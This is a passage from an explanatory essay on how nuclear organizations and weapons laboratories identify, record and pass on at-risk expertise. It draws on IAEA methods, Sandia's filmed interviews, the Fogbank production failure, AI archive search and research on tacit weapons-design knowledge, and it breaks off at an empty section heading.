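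A score can also go out of date when the organization's needs change. ČEZ, which runs the two Czech nuclear plants, adds a rating for how useful the knowledge will be in the future. That seems sensible, because a plant about to replace its analog instruments should not spend two years training someone to repair them.

### Retention plans and yearly reviews

For employees with high scores, the fourth step is a retention plan, usually written by the supervisor. It lists the knowledge at risk, the action to take for each item, the person responsible and a due date. Managers often begin by interviewing the employee to find out what belongs on the list. The options include hiring a successor early, writing new procedures, or keeping the retiree on as a part-time contractor. Managers can also remove the need for the knowledge by replacing the equipment or ending the task, which may be the cheapest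 choice for an obsolete system that one aging expert keeps running.

The IAEA includes a model plan from November 2004 for a mechanical engineer at Sequoyah, a Tennessee Valley Authority plant. The engineer scores 5 × 4 = 20. He is an expert in a pipe stress analysis program that only Sequoyah uses, so no outside course teaches it. A graduate could become proficient in about six months but would need two years of on-the-job training to answer urgent questions quickly. The plan names a backup and a successor, a colleague who has already begun to learn the program. Under the plan, the successor takes an outside course on piping analysis, the engineer compiles a reference library by July 2005, and the successor is due to qualify in September 2005.

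This plan is good in most respects. It is specific, names a second person in case the first leaves, and makes mentoring part of the supervisor's performance review. But it allows ten months for a qualification and estimates two years for real fluency. The successor had a head start, and on-the-job training was to continue, but the supervisor could still mark every dated item complete in September 2005 while the plant had nobody who could answer an urgent question as fast as the expert.

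In the final step, preferably in the last quarter of each year, managers review progress on the plans and look for new risks. They should also revise the scores, since a colleague may have learned the rare skill or an expert may have decided to retire earlier.

### Requirements and tools for regulators

The IAEA's safety standards also require regulators to have a process for developing and maintaining staff competence, as part of knowledge management, and a plan that states how many people they need and what those people must know. Countries choose whether to adopt these standards, but members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, an international treaty, have a firmer obligation. Zimmermann's *Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competences (SARCON)* cites Article 8 of the treaty, which requires a regulator to have adequate competence and staff.

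To help regulators meet the requirements, the IAEA published *Managing Regulatory Body Competence* in 2013. It sorts what a regulator's staff must know and be able to do into four groups, which it calls quadrants:

- the law, regulations and the regulator's own policies
- science and engineering
- the practice of regulation, such as reviewing safety documents, inspecting and enforcing
- personal skills, such as analytical thinking and communication

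Managers list the tasks that each part of the regulator performs and decide which competences each task requires, and at what level. The basic level means general competence in the area, the medium level is enough for routine cases, and the high level is for difficult ones. Staff then rate their own competences, and managers add their assessment of them. The gap is the difference between the required and actual levels.

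Suppose a regulator has to review a digital control system, and the review requires high competence in software reliability. If its only reviewer in that field is at the medium level, she can handle a routine change to the software but may not be able to assess a new design. The regulator can train her, move someone from another department, recruit, or pay for outside advice. To use outside advice, it still needs some expertise of its own. The IAEA expects the regulator to be an "intelligent customer", able to specify the work, supervise it and interpret the results.

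In the IAEA's sample tables, some of a regulator's tasks require much more technical knowledge than others. Reviewing a company's safety case draws on every area of science and engineering in the model, but deciding whether to grant a license requires no specific technical competence beyond a baseline, because the decision relies on the review. A regulator that loses its reviewers therefore can't expect its licensing staff to do the reviews, and it might keep issuing licenses for some time before anyone notices that the reviews have got worse.

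SARCoN, short for Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competence Needs, is the IAEA's method and software for this analysis. It contains questions for all four quadrants and uses the answers to identify competence gaps in a person, a department or the whole organization. The IAEA's *Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competence Needs (SARCoN)* recommends it for regulators of any kind, including those in countries that are only planning their first reactor. The IAEA's 2014 guidance, *Methodology for the Systematic Assessment of the Regulatory Competence Needs (SARCoN)*, is for regulators that oversee nuclear installations, and a 2019 version is for those that oversee radiation sources elsewhere, such as in medicine and industry.

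SARCoN and the scoring method measure different things and work best together. SARCoN can show that a regulator has too little expertise in software today, but not that its best reviewer will leave next year. SARCoN's main weakness is that staff rate their own abilities. They may not recognize what they have forgotten, and some may rate themselves generously if they think promotion depends on it. A manager can correct the ratings only with enough knowledge of the subject, which is least likely where a single expert holds it. Only a test of actual performance could show whether the ratings are accurate. The IAEA's *Systematic Assessment of Regulatory Competence Needs for Regulatory Bodies of Nuclear Facilities* page describes competent staff as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a competent regulator, so even a good result would not prove that the regulator is competent.

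The tools have not led most countries to plan ahead. In December 2018, almost ten years after the IAEA set up a committee on regulators' competence, members from 27 countries met in Vienna. Only a few of the countries had national strategies, though many others had begun work on them, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA says national strategies needed for regulatory competence*.

### How good is the evidence?

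There is good evidence that organizations can carry out these procedures, but very little that the procedures preserve competence. The IAEA describes the scoring method as proven and cites its use at all three of the Tennessee Valley Authority's nuclear plants, but concedes that "implementation is often a weak point". According to the summary of its 2016 conference, awareness of knowledge management had grown, but organizations had rarely made it part of their daily work.

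The IAEA suggests measuring success by whether an organization fulfills more than 80 percent of its retention plans. This measure counts completed activities, so an organization with 20 plans could pass by completing 17, even if the other three were for its only irreplaceable experts. Completing a plan also does not guarantee that the successor can do the job, as the Sequoyah example shows. Most of the other suggested indicators, such as the number of interviews or database visits, also count activity. They are useful for checking whether anyone is doing the work, but a manager could improve all of them without passing on any difficult skills.

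The case studies in the report mostly count activities too. Research institutes belonging to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, identified more than 300 people with critical or unique knowledge and made nine multimedia training modules. Rosatom's equipment makers selected more than 100 successors. At Kozloduy in Bulgaria, managers assessed 225 employees and assigned measures for 58 of them, including five urgent cases. None of the five case studies reports whether successors could later do the experts' work, or compares departments that used the method with departments that didn't. Staff from four of the organizations helped to write or review the report, so the case studies are not independent evaluations.

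Palo Verde had the most encouraging result. It began its assessments after a period of poor performance, and over the six years to 2013 it improved enough to earn an "excellent" rating from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American industry's own evaluator. The assessments may well have helped, but a struggling plant usually changes many things at once, and Palo Verde was also improving its training. The number of high-risk employees rose from 10 in 2009 to 36 in 2010, then fell to 20 in 2013. The early rise could mean that risks grew or that managers got better at spotting them.

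Still, a plant can justify identifying its irreplaceable employees without a controlled trial, because the assessment is cheap compared with losing a key expert, which the IAEA estimates can cost one to two years of that person's salary. Keeping the process going is harder. In its trial, the South Ukraine plant identified 30 key experts among about 1,275 employees, and the managers of the departments involved approved of the method. But the plant had still not made it a regular process when the IAEA published the case study.

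## Writing knowledge down, and what records leave out

Once managers know whose knowledge they could not replace, the obvious next step is to record it on paper or film before that person leaves. The usual methods differ in cost and in what they leave out.

| Method | What it records well | Main cost | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit interview, in the last days or weeks | Open cases, contacts, where the files are | An hour or two | Anything the expert doesn't think to mention |
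| Incumbent interview, while the expert is still in the job | Reasons for past decisions, rejected options, rare faults | Many hours, including those of a knowledgeable colleague | Skills the expert cannot explain |
| Filmed task | Movements, order and timing | Filming, editing and indexing | Faults that did not occur on the day |
| Desk guide, a manual for one job | Routine steps and deadlines | Days of writing, then regular updates | Judgment in unusual cases |
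| Design and test archive | Drawings, measurements and results | Storage, scanning and librarians for decades | Reasons, and anything nobody measured |

In an exit interview, Ruth, the earthquake specialist in the scoring example, would probably hand over her contacts and list her unfinished cases. In an incumbent interview a year earlier, a colleague could go through an old case with her, with the file open, and ask why she had rejected the company's first calculation. Her successor could then try the next case using the recording and take any unanswered questions to Ruth, who would still work there. Martin, the license coordinator, may need to leave only a good desk guide.

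### Sandia's filmed interviews

Sandia, the weapons laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads, began filming its designers in about 1994. It already kept their drawings and test documents, as the Energy Department required. But according to McMahon (2019), in *Knowledge Management and Preservation in Selected Long-Term Activities*, it had no way to preserve their tacit knowledge, and no new weapon designs were expected that would let them pass it on at work.

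Within about two years, the project had recorded about 50 designers on 350 hours of tape, an average of seven hours each, though at least one sat for as long as 20. It had another 150 people on its list. Sandia National Laboratories' *Innovative Data Retrieval Technology Helps Labs Preserve Weapons Technology Knowledge* describes the method. Keith Johnstone, a weapons engineer who helped start the project, usually invited one or two of the designer's colleagues to join in, because their conversation showed how they had solved problems together. He wanted to know why they had made their choices, and which ideas they had dropped only because the technology of the day could not support them. The interviews also covered management and politics where these had affected the weapons, according to Sandia's 1996 summary for *TECH NUGGET–Knowledge Preservation*.

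The team understood that nobody would watch hundreds of hours of tape to find one remark. One member, James Borders, devised software that linked each transcript to the video, so an engineer could type a keyword and jump to the moment when someone said it. The team promised the designers that a new generation could use the material at their desks.

According to McMahon, the collection grew to more than 1,500 hours and was available on Sandia's classified network for over a decade, but the new generation did not use it. Watching all of it would take one person about nine months of full-time work. McMahon doesn't explain why keyword search didn't help. One likely reason is that a young engineer with an electrical fault cannot guess which words a designer would have used for a similar fault in 1970. In 2012 retirees who knew the subject picked out clips of five to ten minutes and sorted them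 by topic for a searchable video channel.

Interviewers need to know the subject too. Sandia also spent a decade making a documentary about the people behind the nuclear tests. Al Chabai, who had worked in the testing program for decades, suggested many of the participants and conducted most of the interviews. The producer did some herself but told Sandia Lab News (2016) that she didn't know enough to ask the questions Chabai could. An institution that waits until a whole generation is retiring may lose its best interviewers along with the people they should interview.

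In 2019, Sandia's nuclear waste program instead began by asking newer and older staff how they preferred to learn and find information. It then filmed a three-day workshop and, within a year, six four-hour sessions in which an expert took questions from 15 to 20 colleagues. Janette Meacham, who leads the work, thought the answers to questions were the most valuable part of the workshop. *Retaining knowledge of nuclear waste management*, in Sandia Lab News, reports that the program's 180 employees visit the site with the recordings and transcripts about 2,000 times a month, or about 11 times each. These visits don't prove that people found answers, but they are a great improvement on ten years of disuse.

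### Archives that need people who remember

Old paper records can be as hard to use as old film. The Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado made most of the plutonium cores still in American warheads, and its staff documented the work from 1952 until the plant shut down in 1989. *Raiders of the lost archive* (Coggeshall 2020) recounts that the documents then went into a vault in Denver, where almost everyone forgot them. Around 2000 Frank Gibbs, who had overseen the closure of the site, sent a colleague to retrieve them for Los Alamos, but the colleague could scan only some of the technical reports. Work on the rest restarted in 2019. By July 2020 Los Alamos could quickly retrieve about a quarter of the technical reports by computer, and it expected a full searchable index to take several more years.

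Savings from the archive had already covered some of the cost of this work. Staff were planning experiments that would have cost NNSA $2.5 million when former Rocky Flats employees at Los Alamos remembered that the plant had done them years before. Within 20 minutes the laboratory had 29 useful documents, which saved the money. If those employees had already retired, the laboratory would probably not have known that the documents existed and would have repeated the experiments.

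Even a well-indexed archive would not have been enough to restart production. Bob Putnam, who once ran the program to make plutonium cores at Los Alamos, compared working from the Rocky Flats documents to recreating the Sistine Chapel from drawings.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead that the US Navy carries on submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s. In the early 1990s, when nobody expected to need more, officials decided to end production. Y-12 later dismantled the production line and kept only a small pilot plant that could make test quantities.

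In 2000 NNSA needed Fogbank again for the W76 life-extension program, which would keep the warhead in service for decades longer. By then, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), the agency no longer knew how to make Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left.

NNSA ranked Fogbank among the program's highest risks. It planned to open a new production plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practice in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute material. GAO found that the agency did not carry out any of these plans effectively.

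The new plant was due to start work in March 2005 but started about a year late. Y-12 had not built a manufacturing facility for 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments, and argued with NNSA about which safety rules applied. The manager of the W76 program, who most needed the plant, had no authority over its construction. NNSA used the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003 and then moved the money to other warheads. When it paid for more work there in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product, but they still did less work than planned.

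NNSA dropped the substitute for Fogbank in 2000. Los Alamos could not yet show by computer simulation that another material would behave as Fogbank did, and the Navy preferred one that had worked in nuclear tests. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before. Yet NNSA had warned, in its own report on lessons from the earlier refurbishment of the W87 warhead, that having made something in the past did not guarantee being able to make it again. GAO concluded that NNSA had followed such guidance only selectively.

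In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due that September, was finished a year late. GAO put the overrun at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for a revived attempt at a substitute, and $24 million to keep Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads, on standby and its technicians' skills current. The Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War* adds the $69 million to the cost of the substitute, but GAO's total already includes that cost. The overrun was about 2 percent of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected the W76 program to cost. The delay also forced the Navy to replace aging parts in its old warheads while it waited.

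*Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, from The War Zone, describes a 2009 article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* that explained the technical failure. Since most of the original staff were gone, engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records. Their Fogbank was purer than the old material but did not work properly, because it lacked an essential impurity that the old process had happened to leave behind. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they had never documented or controlled it. Once the new team understood this, it could add the impurity deliberately and monitor the amount.

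A bakery could have the same problem. Its bread rises well because of minerals in the local water, but the recipe lists only "water". When the bakery moves to another town, the new bakers follow the recipe exactly and get flat loaves. The old bakers couldn't help either if they had never thought about the water.

Even if Y-12 had kept every document from the 1980s and filmed every engineer, the records would not have shown which impurity made the process work, because no one knew. The original staff might still have saved the new team some time, because they had seen similar production failures. If production had never stopped, Y-12 would have gone on making good Fogbank without anyone knowing why, at least until a supplier or a safety rule changed.

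Keeping physical samples and raw measurements, even those that seem irrelevant, lets later staff look for things the original makers never thought to write down. Sandia's collection of old weapon hardware offers some of this benefit. John Whitley, a manager there, says in *Hardware from old nuclear weapons systems becomes valuable teaching resource* (2015) that engineers can often learn much more by handling the objects than from drawings and reports alone.

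### Lost expertise or bad management?

The cause of the Fogbank delay became a political question. In May 2009 the Los Angeles Times wrote that the delay appeared to confirm fears that retiring Cold War scientists were taking their knowledge with them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) replied that GAO had found terrible management, not a lack of technical expertise. Two months later, responding to a similar article in the Washington Post, the center's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) said, more mildly, that bad planning had mattered at least as much as any shortage of trained staff.

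NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In a statement reproduced in the center's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that any new production line for such a complex material runs into difficulties, but conceded that retirements had made the job harder.

Each side had something at stake. Supporters of a proposed new warhead had used Fogbank to argue that the country could not keep refurbishing old ones forever. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* instead concluded from the recovery that existing programs can maintain the weapons until eventual disarmament. NNSA was defending its own record.

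The dates suggest that the arms-control analysts were right about the missed deadline. The new plant opened in about March 2006, and NNSA says that it has made usable Fogbank since spring 2008. Relearning the process therefore took about two years, as the agency had estimated. If the plant had opened on time, two years of relearning would have ended in spring 2007, a few months before the first warhead was due. However, the work might have taken longer without the Code Blue emergency.

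But they were wrong to play down the loss of expertise. NNSA needed two years to relearn the process because almost everyone who knew it had gone. Lost experience may also explain some of the bad management, because GAO blamed the construction problems partly on the long gap since Y-12 had last built such a plant. The best reading is that lost knowledge created a problem NNSA could have solved on time, and poor management caused the delay.

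NNSA recovered the knowledge, and by its own account the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. It now understands the material better than the original makers did. But the wider risk remained. Defense News reported a 2019 GAO finding that NNSA faced a similar problem with specialized materials for explosives, because earlier staff had documented the recipes poorly or workers rarely practiced the processes.

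### Searching nuclear records with AI

Language models, AI systems that read and write text, may make the older archives easier to search. A user can describe a problem in ordinary words, and the software can find passages with a similar meaning even if they use none of the same terms. This would help young engineers who don't know which keywords were used in the 1970s.

American power plants have taken up such tools quickly. *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (Patel, 2026) describes the decades of operating experience, research and regulatory guidance that plant staff have to search. In August 2026 the California company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, an assistant for searching this material, which it developed with the industry's main safety, research and lobbying organizations, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for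 US nuclear fleet* (2026). During 2026, AI tools were offered at nearly all of the country's 94 reactors and accepted at most of them, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

The NRC has moved more cautiously. It delivered its first internal AI tool, SimplifAI, in 2025, according to NRC slides. Its list of AI uses also includes a service that gives staff secure access to several leading language models for research and analysis. Basia Sall, the chief data officer, told FedScoop that adopting AI too fast would have set the commission back (*NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests*, 2026). By September the commission was rewriting its AI strategy (Wilkinson, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*, 2026).

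In a demonstration, the Department of Energy, two national laboratories, Microsoft and the company Everstar used AI to convert a reactor's safety analysis, written for the department, into the documents that the NRC requires for a license. The American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* describes the method, called retrieval-augmented generation. The software first finds relevant passages in source documents, which here included the NRC's main document archive and federal regulations. The model then drafts each section from those passages and cites them, which makes it less likely to invent facts. Experts also wrote detailed instructions for the model for each step. Like desk guides, these instructions can contain only what the experts managed to put into words.

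The published figures on these tools mostly concern speed and adoption, such as the months that Sall says AI has cut from licensing reviews, and do not establish how accurate the tools are. Citations help a reviewer catch an invented fact, because the reviewer can open the source, but they help much less when the software has overlooked an inspection report that contradicts its answer. To measure how often the tool misses relevant documents, a regulator could ask veterans, before they retire, to write 100 questions about old cases and list the documents that a good answer to each needs. The regulator could then count how many of those documents the tool finds.

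Secrecy makes this harder at the weapons laboratories. A commercial assistant on the open internet cannot search Sandia's filmed interviews or the classified library at Los Alamos. A laboratory has to run the model on its own classified computers and control what each user can get from it, since staff may see only the secrets their work requires. Much of the material also has to be scanned first. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Vault* (2020) describes six digitizing labs at the library, and the 2024 edition was still reporting on the conversion of important weapons data.

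Language models might eventually help with the interviews too. A model given a designer's old reports could generate better-informed questions than Sandia's film producer could, and do so for hundreds of employees at little cost. An experienced colleague should still read the transcripts, because a newcomer would have trouble noticing missing questions.

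## Teaching judgment that cannot be written down

A recording can capture only what an expert can put into words. One weapons designer told the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi about trying to write a classified textbook on nuclear weapons design and failing because the subject was "too dynamic". People pick up this kind of knowledge, if at all, by working on the same problems as someone who already has it. In 1995, MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work for long enough, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

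### The uninvention argument

Their article, which reappeared in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), disputes the common view that nobody can ever unlearn how to build the bomb. The argument has four steps:

1. Designing and making a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
2. People acquire tacit knowledge by practicing alongside someone who has it, and lose it if they stop practicing.
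3. If design and production halted for long enough, perhaps two generations, nobody would be left to learn from.
4. Engineers who later wanted the weapons back could not simply copy old plans. They would have to reinvent part of what their predecessors knew.

The first evidence that designing nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge comes from the wartime project at Los Alamos. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought that three experienced physicists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of an atomic bomb. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. The physicists had understood the principles well, but many practical tasks that had looked simple turned out to be hard. As the sociologists admit, this doesn't quite prove that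 the work took tacit knowledge, because the physicists might have lacked explicit knowledge from other fields, such as metallurgy.

"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers relied heavily on computer simulations but described them as approximations, and said it took experience to know when to trust them. They also had to judge physical parts. In the late 1980s, factories sent Livermore's designers 150 to 200 questions a month for each weapon system, asking whether flaws such as a small nick or scratch on a part mattered. A newcomer with the right background in physics needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

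The designers had a motive to stress judgment, since many opposed a ban on nuclear testing and argued that judgment depended on testing. But neither laboratory staff who supported a ban nor the computing specialists, who had the most reason to defend calculation, denied the role of tacit knowledge. This makes the designers' testimony more credible, at least for the sophisticated weapons that most of them had worked on. Simpler weapons probably demand less judgment.

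The evidence from other countries' programs is more mixed. The Soviet Union had a detailed description and diagram of an American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and decided to copy it. The work still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. When Yuli Khariton, who led the design team, asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Britain also set out to copy the American bomb, with the help of more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, and took five years.

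Every later program that historians have documented well took longer than the first, as the argument predicts. But these countries also had to produce their own nuclear material, so nobody can tell how much of the delay came from missing skills. Their first tests all seem to have succeeded, even though most of the countries had little personal contact with earlier designers. Livermore did worse, although it opened in 1952 with access to Los Alamos's documents. Relations between the two laboratories were poor, and Livermore's first three tests failed or disappointed, partly because it chose unfamiliar designs. It had no success until 1955. Good documents and years of hard work can evidently replace personal instruction, but they don't save much time.

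MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore predict partial reinvention and do not claim that rebuilding would be impossible. They give three reasons not to exaggerate the difficulty. Later engineers would know that the task could be done, which would spare them some doubts and false starts. They could borrow skills from civil nuclear power and other industries. And a cruder weapon might need less skill than those in today's arsenals. Fogbank's recovery fits this prediction on a small scale, since engineers had to rediscover part of an old process and succeeded.

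### Has the chain been broken?

The United States has not had the complete halt that the argument describes, so the argument remains untested. The country stopped nuclear testing 34 years ago, a little more than one generation, but its laboratories have continued to maintain and refurbish weapons. MacKenzie and Spinardi also raised a more modest possibility, which they called accidental uninvention. A country might keep its weapons and laboratories while the judgment of the people in charge slowly declined.

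Veterans remembered a warning from an earlier pause, the voluntary moratorium on testing that the United States began in 1958 and kept for about three years. As senior staff left, the younger ones came to trust their calculations more and more. One veteran recalled that people began "to believe the codes are absolutely true". After testing resumed, an underground test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how aging affected some weapons. They had never understood aging properly, so the mistake didn't come from forgotten knowledge. Without tests to prove them wrong, they had become overconfident within three years.

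Some disarmament scholars would welcome the loss of knowledge that the laboratories fear. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the changes that would make disarmament hard to reverse. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that reinventing the weapons would take long enough for intelligence agencies to detect a country that tried to rearm. This hope is reasonable if every country has dismantled its weapons. While the weapons still exist, however, a government's experts will understand its arsenal less well as their judgment fades, which could make accidents more likely without bringing disarmament closer.

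### What researchers found inside the laboratories

The anthropologist Laura McNamara arrived at Los Alamos as a doctoral student in 1997 and spent six years there observing and doing research. She sat in on classes, went to the Nevada test site with trainees and talked with designers, engineers and technicians. Several of them joked that they were dinosaurs or relics. An engineer whose office was full of souvenirs from twenty years of tests asked her how to save a dying culture.

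McNamara (2006), in *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, nevertheless thought the weapons programs were remarkably healthy. Almost fifteen years after the last test, many of the most experienced people had left, yet nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the arsenal, and Los Alamos was recruiting more new staff than she would have expected. She explained this by arguing that MacKenzie and Spinardi had defined tacit knowledge too narrowly. A test could take several years to prepare and involve hundreds of people, from physicists to crane operators, and she was sure that no single person had ever understood all of it. The knowledge belonged to a community with a shared purpose, and that community could continue by organizing itself around different work.

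Her account also describes how the physicists who designed instruments for underground tests, once among the most powerful groups at Los Alamos, lost status when the work changed. By 2000 the technical staff of their division averaged 49 years old, and one group had lost most of its members to retirement in four years. Some of the veterans began recording their own methods. McNamara watched a retiree annotate data from a 1980s test for readers who had no experience of testing and might not know what could distort the measurements. She suggests that such projects were partly a way for people whose skills had lost status to insist that those skills still mattered. She may be right, but the retiree's concern about misreading the data could still have been valid.

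McNamara's fieldwork is good evidence that a weapons laboratory can survive as an institution after testing ends, but much weaker evidence about the quality of its judgments. She studied how the laboratory produces confidence, and confidence can grow while the basis for it weakens, as it did during the 1958 moratorium. An arsenal's credibility can also go unchallenged because nobody outside the laboratories knows enough to challenge it.

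Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has proposed a "transactional" view of tacit knowledge. In this view, the knowledge exists in people's dealings with one another and changes as their work changes, so it isn't simply lost when individuals retire. The anthropologist Joseph Masco describes one such change in remarks reported by Foreign Policy In Focus. Weapons scientists used to replace each design with a newer one, but Masco now calls them "gerontologists" because they study how old weapons age, a skill their Cold War predecessors needed less. Sims's view is a useful correction to the idea that an institution starts with a fixed stock of knowledge and can only lose it. But a laboratory can gain one skill while losing another, and expertise in aging materials would not fully replace testing experience if a president ordered a new test.

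Hugh Gusterson, another anthropologist, is less optimistic. Gusterson did fieldwork at Livermore for *Nuclear Rites*, a study of the laboratory's culture. A later essay, *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005), compares three generations of designers. The founders invented the basic designs, the next generation refined them through testing, and the third has had to learn mainly from simulations and old weapons. Gusterson calls this trend involution, meaning that the work grows more elaborate but opens up less and less that is new.

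Gusterson and McNamara also disagree about morale. Several of Gusterson's interviewees at Livermore found maintaining old weapons boring, and one compared it to "polishing turds". McNamara found little boredom among the novice and veteran designers she met at Los Alamos. They studied different laboratories and different people, so both may be right. Boredom matters for teaching because a bored apprentice may leave before finishing the training.

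None of these studies refutes the claim that designers learn judgment through shared practice. They mostly disagree about whether the practice that replaced testing teaches equally good judgment. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, senior managers at Livermore and Los Alamos say that stockpile stewardship can build and test expert judgment as nuclear tests once did. Others have disputed this, and observing a classroom cannot settle the question.

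### Pairing, old tests and formal courses

The oldest method is to have a newcomer work with a veteran. In the testing era, a young designer took simulation results to senior colleagues, who criticized them, and the group chose only a few proposals to test. One of Gusterson's interviewees guessed that one idea in twenty reached a test, and had seen men cry over the reaction to their proposals. The process was harsh, but it exposed a newcomer's reasoning to people who had seen similar ideas fail.

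Laboratories continued to pair junior designers with senior ones after nuclear testing ended. McNamara describes a young physicist who spent a summer at Los Alamos as a student, doing simple back-of-the-envelope calculations for a mentor. He joined the laboratory after his doctorate and worked closely with two of its most respected senior designers. They told him how people had designed weapons in the days of testing and when intuition mattered in writing a simulation, which he called "learning the lore".

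Apprentices can also study the records of a past test, predict the result and compare their prediction with what happened. A veteran who was there can explain why the instruments gave a strange reading or why the team changed its plan. Designers have long checked new simulation programs in a similar way, requiring them to reproduce the results of earlier tests before using them.

In this exercise, a trainee who runs a program may get the right answer without understanding much, because designers adjusted their programs to match test results. A better check on judgment would be to ask the trainee, before the program is run, which parts of its answer are likely to be wrong and why. Where possible, the teacher should choose a test that nobody used to adjust the program, and keep the result secret until the trainee has written down a prediction.

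Trainees also have to find the old records. Los Alamos recently launched Terrier, a chatbot on its classified network that searches more than two million documents to answer questions, according to the laboratory's magazine, *National Security Science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). Jennifer Roos, Terrier's technical project lead, says that most of the people who created the laboratory's eighty years of information are no longer there.

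Both Los Alamos and Sandia have added formal courses. In the late 1990s a group of mid-career and senior designers at Los Alamos founded the Theoretical Institute for Thermonuclear and Nuclear Studies, or TITANS. They feared that the laboratory would split into an older generation that cared about the arsenal and a younger one that thought weapons research passé. TITANS is a classified two-year program for people with doctorates. Each student writes a thesis that other experts review, then defends it before a committee of senior designers.

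McNamara observed TITANS classes in 1999. Some of the lecturers had worked on weapons since the 1960s, and they mixed technical lessons with stories of lucky discoveries and embarrassing failures. McNamara thinks the stories helped students feel part of the community. They probably had a technical use too, because a story about a failure can teach a student what a plausible mistake looks like before anyone has noticed it. A textbook usually explains why the final design works instead.

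Veterans of testing set up Sandia's Weapons Intern Program, which takes about a dozen junior engineers from the laboratory's staff each year. The engineers spend a year learning how Sandia connects the Energy Department with the military. Since 2001, students have been able to earn 21 hours of graduate credit toward a master's degree from the New Mexico Institute of Mining and Technology.

The thesis defense and the university credit show that students have learned something, but not whether graduates make better decisions ten years later than colleagues who never took the course. McNamara judged the effect of TITANS from her observations and conversations, without a comparison group. A fair comparison would be difficult because the most motivated young designers are the most likely to enroll. A laboratory could still give graduates and other staff with similar experience the same unfamiliar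 problems, and have reviewers grade the answers without knowing who wrote them.

Training can also provoke political opposition. In 1998 Sandia engineers planned to flight-test a guidance system for a bomb, which managers described as an exercise to maintain design skills. Critics accused the laboratory of evading congressional limits on weapon design, and the program ended abruptly. Calls for practical work have continued, and Scheber (2025) argues that inexperienced designers need more experiments to develop judgment.

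### The Chiles Commission's warning

The courses began after a period when Los Alamos had few young people to teach. Between 1993 and 1995 it cut its workforce from about 15,600 to fewer than 12,500. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999), which Congress ordered and which is better known as the Chiles Commission, reported that the laboratory hired about 115 scientists and engineers from 1993 to 1996 while more than 400 left.

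All eight members of the commission agreed on its recommendations. They criticized the Energy Department for having no comprehensive plan to manage knowledge and replace its experts across the weapons laboratories and plants. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal agency, had already recommended in December 1993 that the department maintain access to nuclear weapons expertise. The department replied within two months, but its implementation plan dates from February 1996, according to the department's *Rec. 93-6 Maintaining Access to Nuclear Weapons Expertise*. By then, Los Alamos was most of the way through its four years of heavy losses.

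The problems continued after the commission's report. In February 2001 the Panel to Assess the Reliability, Safety, and Security of the United States Nuclear Stockpile (2001) told the Senate that it had found "deep morale and personnel problems" in the weapons program. The situation had improved by 2005, when GAO found that the contractors' methods of recruiting and keeping critically skilled workers were generally effective, although about 37 percent of these workers were at or near retirement age. Recruiting alone does not solve the problem, because new staff learn judgment from the people who are about to retire. The Pentagon was worried enough about its nuclear workforce to appoint Chiles to lead another study building on the first, according to *Preserving a Nuclear Workforce* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

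There were never many potential teachers. One of MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees counted about 80 good designers in the country at the peak, around 1976, and about 50 in the late 1980s. Another put the late-1980s figure at about 70. D'Agostino, who led NNSA until 2013, later put the number with testing experience in the low to middle teens. These estimates may not count quite the same people, but differences in definition cannot explain so large a decline. If the last veterans retired as soon as D'Agostino expected, none has been on the staff since about 2018. Some may have stayed longer, and retirees can return as advisers.

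The training times point to a similar conclusion. A designer who joined at 27 and had completed ten years of training when testing ended in 1992 would now be 71. One who had trained for five years, just long enough to become useful, would be 66. The next generation already leads Los Alamos's design division. John Scott, its leader in 2024, joined in 1998, six years after the last test, according to IGCC's *John Scott of Los Alamos National Laboratory Weighs In on the Changing Nuclear Landscape*.

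### How long and how many

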